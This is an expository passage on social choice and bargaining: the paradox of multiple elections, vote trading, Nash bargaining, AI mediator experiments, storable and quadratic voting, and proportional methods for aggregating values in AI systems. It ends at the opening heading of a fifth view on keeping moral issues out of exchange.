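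### When one answer depends on another

Separate votes can go badly wrong when preferences are not separable.

Suppose a town can afford any two of a pool, a library and a tram, but building all three would bankrupt it. One third of voters want the pool and the library, another third want the pool and the tram, and the rest want the library and the tram. Everyone votes for their two favourites, so each project wins two-thirds of the vote. The town builds all three, which is the outcome everyone wanted least.

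The Park and Kadane proof no longer works here because it assumes that people who support the library keep supporting it whatever else passes. But once the pool and the tram have passed, every voter would rather drop the library.

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that when people vote on several propositions separately, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose. This happened in the town, where nobody voted for all three projects. *A strong paradox of multiple elections* (Scarsini, 1998) shows that all the combinations sufficiently close to the winning one can also have no votes.

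In November 1990, voters in Los Angeles County faced 28 statewide propositions. In an earlier version of their article, Brams and colleagues examined ballots from about 1.8 million of these voters and found that none had chosen the combination that won in the county. They admit that this is not very surprising, because 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers.

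Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are better evidence. The county's voters approved the first and third and rejected the second, a combination that fewer than 6% of them had chosen. About 26% had voted for all three and 25% against all three. If many voters wanted a complete environmental programme or none, the separate votes gave them neither. But voters may have seen the bonds as unrelated, in which case the result is merely odd, and we can't tell from the ballots which was true.

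When issues are linked, voters also have to guess how the other votes will turn out, like the legislator whose support for assisted dying depends on a separate vote to fund end-of-life care. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker discuss this problem in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*. It may also be unclear where one issue ends and the next begins, so Feld and Grofman ask how easily someone could manipulate separate votes by choosing how to divide the question.

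### How supporters of separate votes reply

Separate votes can still handle linked issues. The simplest remedy is to hold the votes in sequence and announce each result before the next vote. The legislator would then know whether the funding had passed, and the town would avoid bankruptcy, although the order of the votes might decide which project it went without.

Another remedy is to combine only the issues that depend on each other. Brams and colleagues suggest letting people approve as many combinations of answers as they like, or rank them. They worry that ranking more than about eight combinations, the number three issues produce, would be a burden. A policy assistant could keep the number down by first asking people whether their answer on one issue depends on the result of another. Issues that nobody links could stay separate, which is consistent with the single-subject rules that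 many US states apply to legislation.

Supporters also have a good answer to the objection that a majority would overturn the issue-by-issue outcome for the three blocs. In a majority cycle, a majority would overturn any outcome, including "both pass".

In Anscombe's paradox, voters 1, 2 and 3 each win on one issue. They may be content if that is the issue they care about most, but they may just as well have lost on the two that mattered to them. A policy assistant that already has everyone's answers can at least count how many people lost on most issues and ask them how much they mind.

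The objection about intensity is harder to answer. Even if we reasonably distrust people's reports of how strongly they feel, nobody in Kadane's committee has to compare one person's feelings with another's. All three voters lose 40 cents and would accept a single motion to scrap the taxes, but a mediator who kept strictly to separate votes could not propose it.

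## Third view: trade support on one issue for support on another

A mediator who takes this view would propose scrapping all three taxes in Kadane's committee. That motion is a trade, because each voter gives up two taxes they profit from to escape one that costs them more than those two bring in. Supporters of logrolling think many public disputes allow deals like this, and that a mediator should look for them.

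### The argument from intensity

The classic case for vote trading comes from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *Simple Majority Voting*, they imagine one man who passionately opposes a measure and another who slightly favours it. If they vote on that measure alone, their votes count equally and cancel out. Both would be better off if the first man could win the second's vote by supporting him on another issue.

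Vote trading changes a result only when the minority feels more strongly than the majority, since otherwise the majority can match any offer. Buchanan and Tullock therefore see vote trading as some protection for minorities. Their example is a law to deny Southern Democrats, then a distinct bloc in Congress, access to free radio time. It might win 51% in a national referendum even if few of its supporters cared much about it. They argue that it would fail in Congress because its opponents would promise support on other bills to anyone who voted against it.

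A minority needs something to offer, though. If the same 60% of people outvote the other 40% on every question, the 40% have nothing to trade, because the majority wins every vote without them.

Buchanan and Tullock's longer example is a township of 100 farmers who share the cost of repairing local roads. Only four or five farmers depend on each road, so if the township votes on each repair separately, almost everyone votes no and the roads decay. Farmers who trade votes can get their roads repaired. Buchanan and Tullock admit that the township will then spend too much, since each deal needs only 51 farmers and the other 49 help pay for it.

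They also considered replacing the deals with a formula for when a road needs repair. They thought this could work for a set of similar decisions, but found it "inconceivable" that any formula could weigh irrigation in the West against dredging Baltimore's harbour. The decision rules that AI systems learn from people's preferences also cover similar cases, such as patients waiting for a kidney. People who disagree about unrelated laws would still have to bargain.

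Tullock went further and claimed that trading would lead a group to the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Casella and Macé point out that the Park and Kadane result undermines this, since trading can at best return the group to the outcome of separate votes. The argument from intensity is stronger and doesn't depend on Tullock's claim.

### Explicit and implicit trades

In an explicit trade, people exchange a vote on one issue for a vote on another. Blocs A and B can do this with issues X and Y, which would each fail by two blocs to one without a deal. If A agrees to vote for Y and B agrees to vote for X, both issues pass by two to one. A and B each end up 4 better off, while C, which votes against both, loses 2.

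The deal works because each bloc trades a pivotal vote, one whose reversal changes the result. Casella and Macé explain that any swap that benefits both sides must include a pivotal vote from each. If there were five blocs and Y was failing by four to one, A's support would not help B pass it. A mediator therefore has to know how close each vote is as well as what people want.

In an implicit trade, someone puts X and Y into one bill. A and B both prefer the whole package to nothing, so it passes by two blocs to one. The payoffs are the same as before, but nobody has to rely on a promise. With separate votes, whichever bloc won first could break its promise before the second vote.

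Buchanan and Tullock also apply the term "implicit logrolling" to party programmes. A party offers a mixture of policies, and some voters support it because of one policy while disliking the rest. Drutman's example of a party that wins with unpopular policies is implicit logrolling in this sense.

### What an AI mediator could add

People often miss good trades when they negotiate by themselves. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, give two reasons. Negotiators hide what they want because the other side could use it against them, and they tend to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Yang and Nyarko cite an analysis of 32 earlier studies, which found that in about one agreement in five, both sides wanted the same outcome on some issue and still failed to get it.

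An AI mediator can question people privately, and Bergen and Kraus point out that their system can talk to all the negotiators at once. An AI mediator can also search far more combinations than a person could. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs. With ten issues, each pair has 90 ways to swap a concession on one issue for a concession on another, for a total of 445,500 possible swaps. Some deals need three people, with the first helping the second, the second helping the third and the third helping the first. No two of them could make such a deal alone, so people can easily miss it in conversation, but software can check for it.

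In January 2026, Yang and Nyarko tested an AI mediator with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In one randomly chosen group, after a pair reached a deal, the language model GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately and used both interviews to draft a new deal meant to improve on the first. The new deal replaced the old one only if both sides accepted it, which they did 87% of the time. People in this group were more satisfied with their final agreement than people who negotiated without the AI, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale.

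The timing makes it safer to be honest. A buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it while the price is open, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can mention the deadline and they can agree on a quick handover. The AI's proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. Older software, which calculated better deals from preferences people entered before negotiating, had much less success. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it.

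A mediator could try the same approach on public issues by letting the group vote on each issue separately and then suggesting packages to replace the results. But the web domain had one buyer and one seller, and either could refuse the new deal. If all three blocs had to consent, C would refuse every package of X and Y.

### Brokers who buy and sell votes

Economists proposed a central broker for votes long before language models existed. *Centralized vote-trading* (Koford, 1982) describes a legislature whose members trade only with party leaders, so no member has to find a partner with exactly the opposite needs. The leaders set prices at which they buy the votes they need and sell promises to pass or defeat particular bills. A member gives up votes on bills that matter little to them and buys a promise on a bill that matters a lot.

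The leaders in Koford's model are unusually public-spirited. Casella and Macé note that these leaders cooperate to do as well as possible for their members. Koford meant the model to represent an efficient legislature and accepted that it would need changes to describe a real one.

Philipson and Snyder (1996), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in an Organized Vote Market*, describe a market run by one manager, where members of the minority can pay members of the majority for their votes. Under its rules, the manager completes the trade only if every member of the majority offers to sell, so each of them has a veto.

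An example from Casella and Macé illustrates why the veto matters. Ann gains 12 from a proposal, Alex gains 10 and Bob loses 30, so it would pass by two votes to one. If Bob pays Ann and Alex 13 each and the proposal fails, both are better off than if it had passed, and Bob has spent 26 to avoid a loss of 30. But Bob needs only one extra vote, so without Ann's veto he could pay Alex 11 and leave Ann with nothing.

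The veto makes every trade the manager completes a Pareto improvement, but it also blocks some trades with large total benefits. An AI mediator could adopt the same rule and propose a trade only when everyone in the original majority agrees to it. The deal between A and B would fail this test because C, who is in the majority against both X and Y, has not agreed to it.

Brokers also have trouble finding out how strongly people feel. *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders* (Casella, Palfrey and Turban, 2014) studies the leaders of a majority and a minority who bargain over a single decision. Each leader knows only how much their own side cares, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

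Suppose the minority's number is *v* and its leader offers to pay *b* for the decision. The majority leader accepts if the majority's number is below *b*, which happens with probability *b*. The minority's expected gain is therefore

*b* × (*v* − *b*),

which is highest when *b* = *v*/2. The minority offers only half of what the decision is worth to it, so it wins only when it cares at least twice as much as the majority. That happens a quarter of the time. To maximise the total benefit, it should win half the time.

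Trading still does much better than a simple majority vote in this model, achieving 94% of the greatest possible total benefit on average, compared with 75%. In laboratory experiments, Casella and colleagues found that trading through leaders helped, but that the minority won too rarely, as the model predicts. An AI broker that knew both numbers could remove the remaining loss, but each leader would have a reason to misreport their own number.

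### Who has to agree

A mediator also needs a way to choose between possible deals. A well-known method is the Nash bargaining rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It starts from what each party would get without a deal and rules out any outcome that leaves a party worse off than that. It then picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains:

max over *x* of (*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂) × …

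Here *u*₁(*x*) is what outcome *x* is worth to the first party, and *d*₁ is what that party gets if there is no deal.

Multiplying the gains favours balanced deals. Gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 7 and 1 have a product of 7, even though both pairs add up to 8. The rule also avoids comparing one person's feelings with another's, because if A doubled all of its numbers, every product would double and the same deal would win.

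For the three blocs, the no-deal outcome is "neither passes", which is worth 0 to everyone. The result depends on whether C is a party to the negotiation:

| Outcome | Gains of A, B and C | Product if only A and B are parties | Product if C is also a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither passes | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | **0 (chosen)** |
| Both pass | 4, 4, −2 | **16 (chosen)** | Ruled out, as C loses |
| Only X passes | 5, −1, −1 | Ruled out, as B loses | Ruled out, as B and C lose |
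| Only Y passes | −1, 5, −1 | Ruled out, as A loses | Ruled out, as A and C lose |

If A and B are the only parties, the rule selects the package. If C must also agree, the rule rejects the package and the blocs have no deal. A lottery would not help, because any chance of either issue passing makes C worse off on average.

A program that applies this rule must first exclude outcomes that leave any bloc with a loss. For "only X passes", the product of all three numbers is 5 × (−1) × (−1) = 5, so a program that looked only for the largest product would choose this outcome, which two of the three blocs oppose.

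The choice of parties therefore determines the outcome before any bargaining starts. In a legislature, A and B have a majority and don't need C's consent. A mediator who works for all three blocs has less excuse for leaving C out. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) calls this kind of result a "harmful exclusion." In its experiments, language models represent three constituencies and vote on plans under either majority rule or unanimity. A harmful exclusion occurs when the plan that passes gives any constituency less than it would have received without a deal, which is what happens to C under the A-B package.

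Requiring unanimity protects C only if C's representative votes against plans that harm C. In these experiments, a representative can vote for a plan that harms its own constituency, and the vote still counts.

A mediator could also look for something to offer C. Suppose a third issue, Z, is worth 5 to C and −1 to each of A and B. If all three issues pass, each bloc gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. The product of these gains is 27, and the Nash rule now selects this package even though everyone has a veto. But A and B would each get 4 by passing X and Y without Z, so they have no reason to include C unless the voting rule or the mediator requires it.

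### Experiments with AI mediators

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether AI mediators propose trades. Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people in the United States to play an online seller in an invented dispute with a buyer played by the language model GPT-4o. The buyer believed the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey. The seller had refused a refund, and each had posted a bad review of the other.

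The buyer and seller had four issues to settle: the refund, the two reviews and whether anyone would apologise. Before the discussion, each seller divided 100 points among these issues and could earn a bonus for doing well on the ones they valued most. The buyer always put 57 points on the refund and 14 on keeping its review up. Sellers put an average of about 30 points on getting that review removed, so there was often room for a trade.

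An AI mediator watched the conversation in 55 disputes, a human mediator did in 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. The human mediators were other online recruits with no professional training. A small version of GPT-5 decided when the AI mediator should step in, and the full version wrote the message. All the mediators could see both sides' points, so the experiment did not test whether an AI can discover people's priorities by questioning them.

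Mediators could speak after every message from the buyer or seller. The AI used 38% of these opportunities to suggest a trade-off, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Its suggestions were also more specific. In one case it proposed that the buyer apologise briefly and that the seller remove a review and give 20% store credit, whereas human mediators tended to say that both sides would have to compromise. Some of the gap may reflect fuller messages, since the average AI message served about three purposes and the average human message only one.

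The evidence that these suggestions led to better deals is weaker. Hale and Gratch measured the two sides' combined points. The AI's advantage over human mediators appeared to grow as the two sides' priorities differed more, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The parties walked away from 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

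The dispute was mainly about money and reputation. An apology can involve a principle, but on average sellers assigned the fewest points to receiving one, and nobody had to trade away a moral or religious conviction. We can therefore learn little from the results about issues like assisted dying, where some people may refuse any exchange.

Public disputes usually have more than two sides. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations among several parties over several issues, using six training cases from Harvard Law School on subjects such as healthcare and environmental policy. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties. One AI mediator had only basic instructions, while another first looked for misunderstandings, anger, poor reasoning and breakdowns in communication.

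When the simulated parties were competitive, agreement rose by 10.7 points on a 100-point scale with the second mediator, compared with 7.0 with the basic one and 6.8 with none. When the parties preferred to avoid difficult subjects, agreement rose more without a mediator (17.5 points) than with the basic one (14.3) or the second (13.3). Another language model assigned these scores based partly on tone and shared goals, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the parties found a better trade.

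*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) also focused on how the conversation went, and it used real people. Groups of three completed several tasks, including forming a team and dividing real money under rules that gave some players more bargaining power. People felt more heard and less angry with an AI facilitator that had learned from earlier conversations than with facilitators following expert-written instructions, and it spoke about 25% less often. People who feel comfortable may be more open about their priorities, but the study measured whether the groups agreed on a division of the money, not whether they missed a better one.

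A good proposal doesn't help if people ignore it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had a private value for each colour. In different games, players could use an AI adviser that recommended moves, a coach that commented on their plans or a delegate that acted for them. All three used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

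Players liked the adviser best, with about 44% saying they would choose it again, compared with 19% for the delegate. But groups with access to the adviser or the coach did no better than earlier groups without AI. Groups with the delegate gained more, although this result was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). Trades proposed with the adviser's help created more value than trades players proposed alone, but players often changed or ignored its advice and went back to cautious trades. They had only 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took about ten seconds to respond, so people with more time might follow good advice more often.

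Chips are also much easier to trade than votes. A chip trade between two players leaves the third player's chips unchanged, but when A and B exchange votes, C has to live under both laws.

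## Fourth view: give each group its share of wins over many decisions

C complains that it loses twice under the deal between A and B and gets nothing back. Supporters of the fourth view would ask how C does on the next ten issues. Every yes-or-no vote has a losing side, so they judge fairness over the whole series of decisions. A policy assistant that followed this view would keep a record of each group's wins and losses and use it when advising on the next decision.

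### Why the whole series matters

Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, imagine 100 citizens facing three proposals. A solid group of 55 wants all three to pass, and a solid group of 45 wants all three to fail. The two groups care most about different proposals:

| Proposal | Value of passing to each of the 55 | Value of failing to each of the 45 | Total value on each side |
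|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 165 for, 45 against |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 110 for, 90 against |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 55 for, 135 against |

Under majority rule all three proposals pass, and the votes of the 45 make no difference. Passing proposal 3 is also wasteful, because it hurts the minority much more than it helps the majority. Vote trading cannot help a permanent minority, so the 45 can win only if the voting rule changes.

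### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed one such rule in 2005, with the European Central Bank's regular votes on interest rates in mind. Storable votes work as follows:

1. Everyone receives the same number of votes, for example one per issue.
2. When an issue comes up, each person decides how many of their votes to cast on it.
3. The side with more votes wins, and a coin toss settles ties.
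4. People keep the votes they haven't used for later issues.

In the example, the minority has 135 votes and could put them all on proposal 3. If each member of the majority casts one vote per proposal, proposal 3 fails by 135 to 55. The majority could prevent this by putting 136 of its 165 votes on proposal 3, but would then have only 29 left to defend the two proposals it cares about more.

Now suppose blocs A, B and C each have two votes to divide between issues X and Y. A puts both of its votes on X and B puts both on Y. If C casts one vote against each issue, both pass by 2–1. A and B get 4 each and C loses 2, as in their logrolling deal, but nobody had to make or keep a promise. Casella and Macé describe this as trading votes with oneself.

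C can do better by putting both votes against X. Y then passes 2–0, and X ends in a 2–2 tie, so a coin toss decides it. On average C loses 1.5 instead of 2, while A's expected gain falls from 4 to 1.5. B's expected gain rises from 4 to 4.5, because B never wanted X to pass. If B guessed what C was planning, it could move one of its votes from Y and use it against X. X would fail 3–2, Y would still pass 1–0, and B would get 5.

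The best way to use the votes therefore depends on what everyone else does, and people might find this too hard to work out. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested this with 182 students in its main sessions. The students voted in groups of two, three or six on a series of two or three proposals. For each proposal, a computer gave each student a random value between −100 and 100, and the student earned that amount (ignoring any minus sign) if the vote went their way. Everyone had one regular vote per proposal, plus two or three bonus votes to use whenever they liked.

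The researchers used a scale on which 0 means tossing a coin whenever the group disagrees, and 100 means always choosing the side with more at stake. In theory, storable votes should raise the score from 81 to about 86 for groups of six. Under ordinary voting, a pair that disagrees always ties, so pairs score 0. Storable votes should raise that to 37 with two proposals and 53 with three. But for groups of three with three proposals, the predicted score falls from 86 to 81.

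The actual scores matched these predictions almost perfectly. Nearly all the students cast more votes when they cared more, which was enough to produce this match even though they did not follow the theoretically best strategy. Later experiments by Casella, Palfrey and Riezman included a permanent minority, which won about as often as the theory predicted.

Researchers have also tried the idea on real political issues. Casella and Macé describe a survey of about 600 California residents on four propositions planned for the 2016 ballot. Some respondents used storable votes and others used a simple form of quadratic voting, a related method. The researchers then used the answers to simulate thousands of elections, and the minority won at least one proposition in 30% to 40% of them. On a scale like the one in the laboratory, the new methods scored between 80 and 99, compared with 72 to 95 for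 majority voting. The improvement was modest because majority voting already did well.

*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) reports an earlier test that gave each voter a single bonus vote. Minorities with particularly intense preferences had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest. When they won, total welfare rose 85% to 95% of the time.

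### Quadratic voting

With storable votes, a second vote on an issue uses up as much of a person's supply of votes as the first. In a large electorate, this encourages people to put every vote they can move on their favourite issue, so the result shows which issue they care about most but not by how much.

Quadratic voting fixes this by making each extra vote more expensive. One vote costs 1, two cost 4, three cost 9, and *v* votes cost *v*². Suppose winning is worth *x* to a voter, who believes that each extra vote raises the chance of winning by *p*. The voter's expected benefit, minus the cost, is

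*p* × *x* × *v* − *v*²,

which is highest when *v* = *px*/2. Someone who cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes. With a flat price per vote, the same person would buy either none or as many as they could afford.

In one laboratory experiment that Casella and Macé cite, 90% of groups chose buying votes this way over majority rule after trying both. But if people pay with real money, a rich voter will buy more votes than a poor voter who cares just as much. One solution is to give everyone an equal budget of "voices", an artificial currency, to spend across several issues.

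Suppose each of the three blocs has 100 voices. A spends about 96 voices for X and 4 against Y to make its votes proportional to its payoffs of 5 and 1. This gives it √96 ≈ 9.8 votes for X and √4 = 2 against Y. B spends 4 against X and about 96 for Y. C spends 50 against each issue, which gives it √50 ≈ 7.1 votes against each. X passes by 9.8 votes to 9.1, and so does Y.

The vote is close, even though the payoffs favour X by 5 to 2, because equal budgets give C as much influence as A. These budgets remove the advantage of wealth, but they don't account for C having much less at stake. C could defeat X by spending all 100 voices against it. X would then lose by 12 to 9.8, and C would lose 1 instead of 2.

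Voters can also save voices by cooperating. Casella and Macé give the example of two people who agree on two issues but have different priorities. Each plans to spend 4 voices on their own top issue, which buys 2 votes. If each instead spends 1 voice on each issue, together they still cast 2 votes on each, and each saves 2 voices to use elsewhere. The rising price of votes is meant to discourage people from putting many votes on one issue, but partners can avoid it by splitting the votes between them.

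### What counts as a fair share

Storable and quadratic votes give everyone equal resources but do not guarantee anyone a particular result. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) instead judges fairness by results. It defines a person's proportional share as the total they would get if every issue went their way, divided by the number of people. No rule can always give everyone their share, because if two people disagree about the only issue, the loser gets nothing.

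They therefore propose a weaker standard, proportionality up to one issue. An outcome meets it if each person already has their share of wins or would reach it if one more issue went their way. Suppose one person cares equally about eight issues and another cares about only four of them. The second person's share is half of four, or two wins. If the first person wins everything, changing one result gives the second person only one win, so the outcome fails. An outcome in which each person gets their way on four issues they care about passes.

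The test is easy to pass when there are few issues. With two people and two issues, one person can lose both and the outcome still passes, because changing either result would give them their share of one win. Whenever there are no more issues than people, a person can lose every issue and the outcome still passes, since their most important issue is then worth at least their whole share. All four outcomes for the three blocs pass, so the test does not help a mediator choose among them.

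Conitzer and colleagues prove that choosing the outcome with the largest product of everyone's payoffs, measured from the worst result on each issue, always meets this standard. The Nash bargaining rule uses the same idea but measures payoffs from a different starting point.

The proof imagines that the rule has chosen an outcome that fails the test for someone, whom we can call Dana. Rescale the payoffs so that Dana's share is 1 and everyone else currently gets 1. Dana gets *u*, which is less than 1. Some issue can then be changed so that Dana gains at least as much as the others lose in total. Call their loss *d*. Since Dana would still be below 1 after the change, the new product is at least

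(*u* + *d*) × (1 − *d*) = *u* + *d* × (1 − *u* − *d*),

which is greater than *u*, the old product. (If the others lose nothing, Dana's gain alone raises the product.) The rule would therefore have chosen the new outcome instead.

Taking turns also meets the standard. Each person in turn picks an undecided issue and settles it however they like. But this can miss compromises, as Conitzer and colleagues show with two people and two issues. If each person settles one issue in their own favour, each gets 1. A compromise worth 2/3 to both people on each issue would give each of them 4/3. The product rule never misses such an improvement, although finding the largest product can take a computer a very long time when there are many issues.

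### Counting wins and weighing them

The product rule can be applied to the three blocs if an avoided loss counts as a gain. C, for example, gets 1 if X fails and another 1 if Y fails.

| Outcome | Wins for A, B and C | Value of those wins | Total value | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither passes | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Both pass | 1, 1, 0 | 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Only X passes | 2, 0, 1 | 6, 0, 1 | 7 | 0 |
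| Only Y passes | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 6, 1 | 7 | 0 |

"Neither passes" is the best outcome by number of wins, because every bloc wins at least once and C wins twice. "Both pass" is clearly better by total value. A and B each win one issue either way, but under "neither passes" each wins the one it hardly cares about. The product rule selects "neither passes" here because every other outcome leaves some bloc with no wins.

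This changes if the decisions continue. Suppose twelve pairs of issues like X and Y come up, always with the same payoffs. If each kind of issue passes *k* times, A and B each get 5*k* + (12 − *k*), and C gets 2 × (12 − *k*). The product of the three totals is highest when *k* = 7, and passing one kind more often than the other does not raise it further. A and B then get 40 each and C gets 10, all above their proportional shares of 24, 24 and 8. Separate majority votes would give A and B only 12 each, and passing everything would give C nothing.

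This is the best case for the fourth view. A and B usually get what they care about, and C still wins some decisions. But C would win all 24 decisions under separate votes, so it would not choose this arrangement.

### Making up for past losses

The twelve-round calculation assumes that everyone knows the issues in advance. When they don't, a rule can adjust after each decision. One approach, which the computer scientist Martin Lackner calls perpetual voting, gives each person's vote a weight that depends on how often they have won before.

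Another approach gives people virtual money. Suppose 60 people always disagree with the other 40, everyone earns one coin a day, and winning an issue costs 120 coins. The majority can afford its first win on day 2, and the minority on day 3. By the end of day 6 the majority has bought three wins and the minority two, which matches their shares of the population.

In this simple version, people only say which options they approve of. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends it to people who give each option a numerical value. People can turn down an option they could afford now if they will soon be able to afford a better one, so a group can save up for the decisions it cares about most. The method covers yes-or-no issues by treating "pass" and "fail" as options that cannot both win.

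People seem to accept proportional methods in practice, at least for budgets. In 2023 the Swiss city of Aarau let residents divide 50,000 francs among local projects. Each of the 1,703 voters spread ten points over at least three projects, and the city used a proportional method to pick the winners. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that even voters whose projects lost preferred these methods to majority voting and found them fairer. But someone who loses a vote on a playground may get a bench instead, and moral questions often offer no such consolation.

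### When an AI system averages people's values

The fourth view is especially relevant to AI systems that make a long series of decisions. The best-known example began with the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people said whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable accident. Other researchers later proposed averaging the weights behind people's answers, so that a car could score its options with the averages.

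Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how often a minority would get its way under this method. They treat each list of weights as an arrow. Two groups' arrows point in the same direction if their priorities are the same, and are 180° apart if their priorities are opposite. If the cases are equally likely to differ in every direction, the groups disagree about a share of comparisons equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180°, so at 90° they disagree half the time.

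The average arrow leans towards the majority by more than the majority's size justifies. For a minority of 30%, their method gives the results in the middle column:

| Angle between the two groups | Disputed cases the minority wins with the ordinary average | Disputed cases it wins with the angular mean |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90° | 26% | 30% |
| 150° | 13% | 30% |
| 170° | 4% | 30% |
| 180° | 0% | 30% |

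The minority loses most of its influence when disagreement is greatest, which is when it needs influence most. It can do even worse if people misreport their weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always choose weights that cancel out the minority's, and that whenever both groups settle on stable reports, the majority wins every disputed case.

They also consider taking the median of each weight, which discourages individuals from lying but means the majority always wins. Another alternative is to pick one person at random and use their weights. This gives the minority a 30% chance of having its way, and nobody gains by lying. But a single draw would govern every later decision, and most people would probably not want a stranger's values to control all the cars on the road.

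The angular mean, which Baharav and colleagues proposed in May 2026, avoids this gamble (last column of the table). The ordinary average points in the wrong direction because opposing arrows partly cancel out. The angular mean is the direction with the smallest total squared angle to the groups' arrows, with each group weighted by its size. With two groups, it lies 30% of the way from the majority's arrow to the arrow of a 30% minority, so the minority wins 30% of disputed cases.

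With more than two groups, they prove that the angular mean is never more than

(1 − *a*) × 180°

from the arrow of a group that forms a fraction *a* of the population. Since disagreement equals the angle divided by 180°, each group agrees with at least a fraction *a* of the rule's comparisons in the long run. This count includes comparisons that nobody disputes. The guarantee also needs the cases to be equally likely to differ in every direction. Features such as a patient's age and health tend to go together, so real cases will often break this condition, although the angular mean remained proportional when the researchers tested it on less tidy data.

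The guarantee holds on average over many decisions, but not within every batch, such as one day's list of patients. If two groups have exactly opposite priorities and the cases in a batch differ in only one respect, any fixed list of weights must rank the cases in one group's order, and the other group gets nothing. Baharav and colleagues use nearly identical batches to prove that no fixed list of weights can guarantee proportionality in every batch. The problem shrinks as batches grow, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size.

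They then tested several rules on three sets of real preferences: the Moral Machine data, views on who should receive a kidney, and views on where a charity should send donated food. The table shows the worst-off person's result as a multiple of their proportional share. A figure below 1 means that somebody got less than their share.

| Data | People | Original data, all rules | More divided data: ordinary average | More divided data: angular mean | More divided data: adjusting rule |
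|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moral Machine | 137 | 111 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 30 |
| Kidneys | 404 | 132–135 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 76 |
| Food donations | 19 | 11 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.7 |

People mostly agreed in the original data, so the choice of rule hardly mattered. The researchers created more disagreement by keeping only the two features that divided people most. The ordinary average then left somebody below their share in two of the three datasets, and the angular mean did not. The last column shows Proportional Sequential Borda, a rule that builds each ranking one place at a time and reduces people's influence as they get their way. It did much better than the angular mean because it can adjust within a batch.

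The multiples make the angular mean look more generous than it is. With 137 people, each person's share is less than 1% of comparisons, so a multiple of 1.9 means the worst-off person in the divided Moral Machine data agreed with only about 1.4% of the rule's comparisons. A random ranking would have matched their views half the time, and the equivalent figure for the adjusting rule was about 22%. The angular mean clearly improves on the average for a large minority with shared views, but it offers very little to someone with unusual views.

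### Grave issues and permanent losses

Counting wins treats the death penalty and the design of a banknote as equally important. Weighting each issue by its importance helps in some cases but not all. Suppose two groups face ten issues, and one puts 60 of its 100 points on abolishing the death penalty. Its proportional share is 50 points. It could lose all ten votes and the outcome would still be proportional up to one issue, because reversing the death penalty decision alone would give it 60 points. The product rule would avoid this particular result.

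Storable votes have a different weakness. A minority usually wins only when it cares a lot and the majority cares a little, which is rarely the case in the disputes that divide a country most. On assisted dying or abortion, for example, many people on both sides care deeply, so a majority that saves its votes for the same issue will usually still win.

Decisions that impose harm raise another problem. The usual test of proportional fairness asks whether a group could do better by using its share of the influence on its own. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* that this test makes no sense for burdens such as landfills, because whatever the group chooses will also harm people outside it. They show that some rules that always share out benefits fairly can be notably unfair when sharing out burdens. Counting C's avoided losses as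 gains, as in the calculation above, is therefore not a harmless simplification.

Later wins may also go to the wrong people. If a court executes an innocent man this year, his family gains nothing when opponents of the death penalty win a vote on prisons next year. Kidney allocation has the same problem. The angular mean shares influence among the people who supplied the weights, but a patient who dies on the waiting list doesn't benefit from a later ranking that favours someone else.

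The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected on principle to what he called "checkerboard" laws, which divide wins between two moral camps by treating similar people differently. His example was a law that bans abortion only for women born in even-numbered years. Each side would get half of what it wanted, but neither could defend the law to the women it affected. An AI system that followed the minority's view of whom to save in 30% of accidents would face a similar objection.

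Supporters can reply that people also suffer grave and permanent losses under majority rule, and that the same group may suffer all of them. This reply is strong when a group has lost for years, but it does not justify making someone lose on a matter of life and death because their side won the last three votes. A policy assistant could leave such issues out of its record of wins, but someone would have to decide which issues to leave out.

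## Fifth view: keep some moral issues out of any exchange

Supporters of the fifth view would decide which issues to leave out before any bargaining begins. A mediator could not trade these issues, average people's positions on them or count them towards anyone's share of wins. Supporters argue that some questions concern rights that nobody may sell, that some offers insult the people who receive them, and that an AI system has no standing to settle such matters.

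### Rights that belong to someone else

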